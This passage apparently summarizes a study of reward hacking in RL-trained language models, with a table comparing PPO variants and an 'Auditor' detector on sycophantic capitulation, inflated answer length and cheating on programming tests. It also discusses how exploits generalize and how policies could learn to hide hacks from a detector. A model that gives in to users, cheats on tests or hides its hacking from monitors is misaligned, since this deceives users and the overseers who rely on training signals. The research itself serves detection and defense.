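| Measure | PPO | PPO with drift penalty | PPO with retrained reward model | PPO with Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to users' mistaken objections | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 79.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 341 | 261 | 184 | 157 |
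| Cheats on programming tests | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Solves programming problems | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The drift penalty reduced exploitation, but it also made the model less helpful and worse at programming. The Auditor reduced exploitation much further with almost no loss of helpfulness. However, setting γ too high began to suppress good answers as well.

An Auditor works best on exploits similar to those it was trained on. One trained on answers that gave in to users was also good at recognizing needlessly long answers, but only slightly better than chance at recognizing cheating on programming tests. Exploitation generalized more easily than detection. A Hacker trained only to exploit programming rewards gave in to users 58.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for the starting model.

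Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining a reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the Auditor checks every answer during training. But the Auditor also stops learning before the final policy begins training, so that policy could in principle find exploits the Hacker missed. More generally, penalizing the hacks a detector recognizes can leave undetected ones in place or teach the policy to hide its hacking.

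The method also requires access to the reward model's internal activity. Beigi and colleagues tested it on reward models they had trained themselves, not on judges that follow written instructions. Companies that sell access to models such as GPT-4o-mini usually provide only the text of the verdict, so researchers who use those models as judges could not add this kind of Auditor.
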